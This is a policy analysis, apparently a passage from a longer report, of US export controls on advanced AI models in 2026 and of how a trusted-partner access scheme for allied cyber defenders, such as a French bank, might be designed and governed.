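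Europe has an alternative in Mistral Large 4, whose weights Mistral released in late October. The model has a trillion weights (also called parameters), according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). A French ministry could run it without needing US permission or trusting China, but it would be using a less capable model than the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka still ranked as the best open model in December. Preparing to train a model this large usually takes months, so Mistral had probably started before the ban.

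Another option is an open model from an American company. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and presented it as an alternative to Chinese models. On Amazon's coding test, Ergo completed 65 per cent of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 85 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Raschka put it about six months behind the best closed models. The White House framework does not cover open models and says that nothing in it should restrict them after release, according to the people who described it to Axios. Washington could still decide to restrict future models, but it couldn't take back copies that foreigners had already downloaded.

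Allied governments are spending heavily on their own technology, though not all of the money goes towards replacing Mythos. In July Bitter cited the EU's InvestAI, France's PROQCIMA, Britain's ProQure and Italy's signing of the Volta Declaration as signs of growing independence, with "hundreds of billions of US dollars" behind the effort. The EU had announced InvestAI in February 2025, before the ban. PROQCIMA is a programme to develop quantum computers, which can't run today's language models. These projects show that the allies wanted more independence, but not that they had found a substitute for the American models by December.

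Britain appears to be relying on access to American models for now. Butcher reported in October that the British government planned to use frontier AI to defend its ministries against cyberattacks. The best open models are still months behind in cybersecurity, so it will most likely have to buy from the American companies whose new models its testers had just been unable to access.

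## What would a lasting trusted-partner scheme have to decide?

The diplomats at Evian wanted a way around one ban, which Lutnick withdrew two weeks later. A lasting scheme would have to settle who can become a partner, what a partner gets and promises, who chooses the partners, and how a partner can lose that status. Reports from the summit left nearly all of this open. The US government faced the same choices when it decided which foreigners could buy advanced chips and hacking tools.

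A scheme would also need a restriction to exempt partners from. Since 30 June, no American export control aimed at Mythos 5 has stopped a French bank from using it over the internet. Commerce could write a new control. Mayer Brown suggested that the department might first identify which technical features of a model concern it, then publish a control under 0Y521, a holding category in the export regulations. Developers would know in advance which models needed a licence, and the same public rule could include the exceptions for partners. The alternative is to leave the law alone and let officials and companies agree on customers in private, much as they have since July. That is quicker, but a bank that is refused has no rule to consult and nobody to appeal to.

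### Sorting countries into tiers

The nearest precedent for a country-based scheme is the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published five days before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the weights of the most advanced models, to anyone in any country, but relaxed the requirement for some destinations. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks, describes it as a worldwide framework with three tiers. The top tier held the United States and 18 allies and partners, including every other G7 member, which could get chips fairly freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could get almost nothing. All other countries were in the middle tier, with limits on how much computing power they could import.

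The rule's controls on weights covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train and whose developers kept the weights private, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Officials would presume they should refuse a licence. But the rule did not restrict remote access, so a company in Warsaw could have sent questions to such a model as freely as one in Ohio.

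BIS wanted some control over allies too, because it saw a risk of theft or diversion even when officials had vetted the user and the ally had strong export controls. It wrote that this risk may be greatest for the newest models. Lutnick used similar reasoning in his letter seventeen months later. But BIS also argued that vetted foreign users might find valuable uses for AI that American companies would miss, and gave this as a reason to tailor the controls.

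The rule never took practical effect because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce it. Kharon reports that BIS complained the rule had harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Poland, a NATO and EU member, was in the middle tier.

Formally repealing the rule took another eighteen months. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that when Commerce announced it would not enforce the rule, the announcement was also a rule and should have been submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still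 legally in effect. So when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, the regulations still included a control on model weights that his department declined to enforce.

BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this also removed the legal category for model weights, along with several of the exceptions.

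Under the rule that replaced it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a chip exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that this narrows the bureau's old position that renting out computing power is not an export. The rule attaches a condition to the hardware, which would not work for Mythos because Anthropic's customers receive none.

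The November rule still sorts countries, but mostly by naming the ones Washington distrusts. It adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most to let chips be diverted to others. Subsidiaries of American companies are exempt in all five if the exporter reports the sales. A trusted-partner scheme that used Commerce's current view of countries would probably start by leaving out Brazil, even though it had been one of Macron's guests at Evian five months earlier.

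With a country list, unlike the annex to Lutnick's letter of 26 June, everyone can look up where they stand. But a list causes offence, and it fits the European Union badly. If France were a partner and Poland were not, a French bank with an office in Warsaw would have to keep Mythos away from colleagues who work on the same systems. The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers but let companies earn better treatment than their country. A notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*, describes a status open to data-centre operators outside the arms-embargoed countries if they passed an "intensive application process" that several agencies would review.

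### Exceptions for kinds of user

US export law also has licence exceptions, which are standing permissions. The exporter checks whether a sale meets the published conditions and, if it does, goes ahead without applying for a licence or having an official review the customer first. Some exceptions depend on lists of favoured countries. The contents page in Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 740* includes one such list for encryption products and another that the Diffusion Rule had created for AI.

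The most useful comparison is with the export-control exception for tools that break into or monitor computer networks, because Washington worries about Mythos for the same reason. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* gives the text as of August 2026. The exception depends on both the country and the kind of user. Exporters can send these tools to companies and government agencies in most friendly countries. They generally can't use the exception for government agencies in countries that Washington trusts less, although they can use it for national teams that respond to cyberattacks in a few of those countries.

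Under this exception, banks, insurers and civilian hospitals get what the regulation calls favourable treatment. Even a bank in China can receive some of the tools without a licence if no other export rule forbids it, whereas in June a bank in Paris needed a licence to use Fable 5.

Two other features of the exception would also work well for AI models. It generally covers a user's foreign employees, apart from nationals of a few heavily sanctioned countries. It also bars a sale if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the owner's permission. Under the same rule, the bank could use Mythos to attack its own payment system but not a competitor's.

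The exception does not currently cover Mythos, because none of its product categories was written for AI models. Officials might also find it too lenient for a model that can plan and carry out an attack by itself. According to the law firm Akin Gump, the exception requires no reporting. The exporter judges whether a customer qualifies, so Anthropic would be liable if it misjudged one. That risk might lead it to turn away foreign banks it could legally serve.

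### Approving companies by name

Under the validated end-user programme, the Bureau of Industry and Security vets a company in advance, and exporters can then supply it with the approved items without applying for a licence each time. The bureau's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* sets out the rules as of late 2024. One version was for companies in China and India, and the other was for data centres in any country to which exports of advanced chips required a licence, except countries under an arms embargo.

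Either the exporter or the customer can apply. A committee from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments, chaired by Commerce, makes the decision, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The committee considers the company's record, its ties to other companies, and how well it can guard against misuse and diversion. Although the programme is for named companies, the committee also considers how good the export controls are in the country where the items will go. For data centres, BIS says it may also ask the host government for assurances.

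A validated company can use the items only at approved sites and can't pass them on without permission. It has to keep records and let American officials inspect them on site. Data centres must also report every six months on who their customers are and how those customers use the computing power. Approval in one country doesn't extend to the company's branches in another.

A French bank could probably accept most of this. The inspections would be more awkward, because a record of what the bank asked Mythos also shows where its systems are weak. The French government might not want American officials to read that record. A scheme could have a French regulator, or an auditor whom both governments accept, carry out the inspections and send Washington only reports of suspected misuse.

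The programme's recent history should also worry potential partners. At the end of August 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would remove three chip factories in China from the list. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*, all three belonged to South Korean companies, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC said its Nanjing factory would lose the same status. BIS called the arrangement a "Biden-era loophole", pointed out that no American-owned factory had this privilege, and presented the change as a matter of fair competition between companies.

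The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* took effect 120 days after publication, which gave the factories time to prepare. By the end of the year Washington had given Samsung and SK Hynix licences to bring in equipment for 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. The companies could carry on, but they would now have to renew a previously open-ended permission every year.

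### Which defenders need it most?

Officials applying export law mostly consider whether a user is likely to leak or misuse something. Researchers in AI and cybersecurity also consider how much good the user could do with it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report written mainly for AI developers, proposes "differential access", in which developers arrange access so that defenders gain more from a model than attackers do. It argues that developers usually think about how criminals could abuse a model's new abilities and seldom check whether important defenders could use them safely. Hospitals and banks then go without, while attackers may get similar abilities by using open models, stealing a closed one or building their own.

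The report describes three approaches, depending on how risky a model is. Developers should promote models with modest hacking skills as widely as they can. For riskier models, they should check who customers are and control what each can do. For the most dangerous models, such as those that would give an attacker the abilities of a national intelligence service, they should deny access by default and admit only a select few. In the extreme case, only the developer and governments would have access.

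*Asymmetry by Design* chooses among defenders by how well an organisation could use the model securely and how much everyone else depends on that organisation. The more capable the model, the better a user's own security has to be. In the report's example of a fairly risky model, security firms, infrastructure operators and software suppliers could get controlled access, while small businesses and the general public could not.

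Large French banks would score well on importance, but their security scores would vary, so a scheme built this way might admit one bank and reject another. But developers are better at measuring what a model can do than at finding out whether a foreign company has ties to a hostile government. They would need help from intelligence agencies with that, as the argument over SK Telecom suggests.

The report also sketches four possible schemes. One brings together a small, trusted group of organisations whose work protects many others, so they can find flaws and try out new defences quickly. Glasswing, which Anthropic announced almost a year later, looks much like this. Another gives many independent security researchers monitored access to abilities such as writing attack code, so they can improve open-source software. A third offers early access and money to companies that build security products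 for critical infrastructure.

In the last scheme, the defenders don't use the model themselves. An operator, which could be a government, has sole access to a very capable system and uses it to attack other organisations' networks with their agreement, then tells them what it found. This might be the easiest form of partnership for Washington to accept, because nobody at the French bank would need a login and the nationality of its staff would no longer matter. The bank would have to let the operator into its systems, and it would probably be reluctant if the operator were an American agency. ENISA, which has had Mythos 5 since September, would be a more natural choice for European banks if Anthropic's terms allowed it and the agency had enough staff.

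### What a partner would receive

Remote access is the obvious choice for most partners, because it lets the developer watch for misuse and a bank doesn't need the weights to check its software. The Diffusion Rule also allowed for a middle option between remote access and handing over the weights. BIS expected that American companies might have to store models in foreign data centres to serve vetted customers there, and wanted strict security around them. Anthropic could run Mythos in France on those terms. A French bank's data could then stay in the country, but Anthropic would still control the model and could turn it off.

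A scheme also has to decide how many safeguards to remove. OpenAI's three levels of access show that it is possible to remove some and keep others. A new partner, such as a bank, could begin with a version that finds flaws and suggests repairs but refuses to write attacks, and get the fuller version after some months without problems. Until then, the bank would have to check for itself whether the flaws were real. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests another compromise, in which vetted users work with the full model in a secure environment under supervision.

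### The case of a French bank

Suppose a bank in Paris wants Mythos 5 for its security team, which includes French, American, Indian and Brazilian staff. US law must allow the bank to use the model, and Anthropic must agree to supply it. An export licence permits a sale but doesn't oblige the company to make it.

| Date or scheme | Does US export law allow it? | Does Anthropic supply it? |
|---|---|---|
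| 10 June 2026 | Yes, with no licence needed for the bank or its staff | Only by invitation, and no European bank was reported to have Mythos |
| 13 June | Only with a licence, even for the Americans in Paris on a literal reading | No, the model is off for everyone |
| 27 June | Only with a licence, because the exempt partners are American | No, only to approved US organisations |
| 2 July | Yes, with no licence needed for the bank or its staff | Not yet, because foreign members of Glasswing are still waiting |
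| Country-based scheme | Yes if France is a partner, but the Indian and Brazilian staff may need separate permission | Anthropic still decides |
| Company-based scheme | Yes if the list names the bank, and the exemption can cover all its staff | Anthropic still decides, though it may have backed the bank's application |

On 10 June and 2 July, the bank had no access to Mythos, although the law allowed it. An allied government that negotiated only with Commerce could therefore have been granted everything it asked for without bringing its banks any closer to getting access.

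A country-based scheme would be harder to apply to the bank's staff. A deemed re-export happens when someone outside the United States releases controlled technology to a person from a third country. If Commerce treated access to Mythos as such a release, giving access to the bank's Indian analyst in Paris would count as a re-export to India. The bank would have to sort its security team by nationality, which it may not want to do and employment law might not allow. After the June ban, Greenberg Traurig told companies to consider whether they needed internal controls on who could use their AI tools, based on nationality.

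Lutnick's letter of 26 June avoided this problem by exempting both the partners and their foreign employees. A company-based scheme could copy that and make the bank responsible for checking its own people. Officials might still want to exclude nationals of a few countries, as the exception for hacking tools does.

Ownership also matters. Under the November rule on chips, a company's status depends on where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a French subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as Chinese. A trusted-partner scheme would probably use the same test. The bank in the example would pass, but some of the software firms and contractors it relies on might not.

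### Who should choose?

Leaving the choice to Commerce lets one department act fast, but in June Lutnick imposed and lifted the controls by letter without publishing his criteria. The committee for validated end users brings in more departments and has written factors to weigh. It would be slower, though, and those factors did not keep the South Korean factories on the list.

Developers are well placed to choose partners because they know their customers and can see how they use a model. But they earn money from each partner they admit, and Anthropic's choice of foreign members for Mythos helped damage its relations with officials. Under the executive order of 2 June, developers and the government select partners together. The final version added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies consult, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive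 Order* (2026). Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines, according to Tech Policy Press. The order rules out compulsory approval of that kind, so a partner chosen under it would have no legal right to a model that the developer didn't want to share.

None of these arrangements gives an allied government a vote. Under the validated end-user programme, American departments may ask the host government for promises, but they make the decision themselves. Allies could reasonably ask for a role in vetting their own companies, since French authorities, for example, know French banks better than Commerce does. Washington would then have to rely on an ally's judgement, and might agree to do so if that ally had strong export controls of its own. A joint body could also hear complaints from applicants that one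 side had rejected. Washington seems unlikely to let such a body overrule it when American officials think a customer is dangerous.

### Reliable access and a quick way to stop it

The hardest thing to settle is how access ends. A partner wants to know that it will still have the model next month, while the supplier and its government want to be able to stop a dangerous use immediately. Among the precedents, the South Korean chipmakers got 120 days' notice, while Anthropic had to comply with the letter of 12 June at once.

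The difference is partly reasonable. A machine in a chip factory does much the same work on the last day of a notice period as on the first. Someone who steals a bank's login to Mythos could use it to break into other networks the same night, and a promise of 120 days' notice would be absurd in that case.

A good agreement could set different rules for suspending access depending on the cause. Anthropic could suspend a single account within minutes if it saw signs of misuse, without affecting the partner's other users. Officials could suspend a whole organisation for a few days, but would have to give a reason and either restore access or start a formal review by a fixed date. A change of policy, such as a new government that no longer wanted foreign partners, would require several months' notice. Partners could also keep access to a weaker model during any suspension, as Anthropic's customers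 did in June. Under these rules, SK Telecom would at least have had a procedure for answering the suspicion against it.

These protections would have done much less for anyone on 12 June. Officials said then that the danger lay in Fable 5 itself, so a customer's good conduct made no difference. A notice period would have kept a model they considered unsafe in use for longer. If officials were wrong about the danger, as Anthropic believed, partners would have lost access needlessly. But nobody could have settled that in an afternoon, and the company and the government's testers took more than two weeks to agree on a fix.

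Officials who see the risk as extreme will not want to promise delays. On the day Lutnick lifted the ban, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The article also reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch".

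Giving partners the weights would remove Washington's ability to cut off access, and with it any chance of stopping misuse. A partner with remote access can get better rules about when Washington may cut it off, and perhaps compensation if Washington does so without good reason, but probably not a guarantee that access will continue. The French bank would be wise to use Mythos for work that can wait, such as searching old code for flaws, and to run its daily defences on something that would keep working if the bank suddenly lost access to the model.
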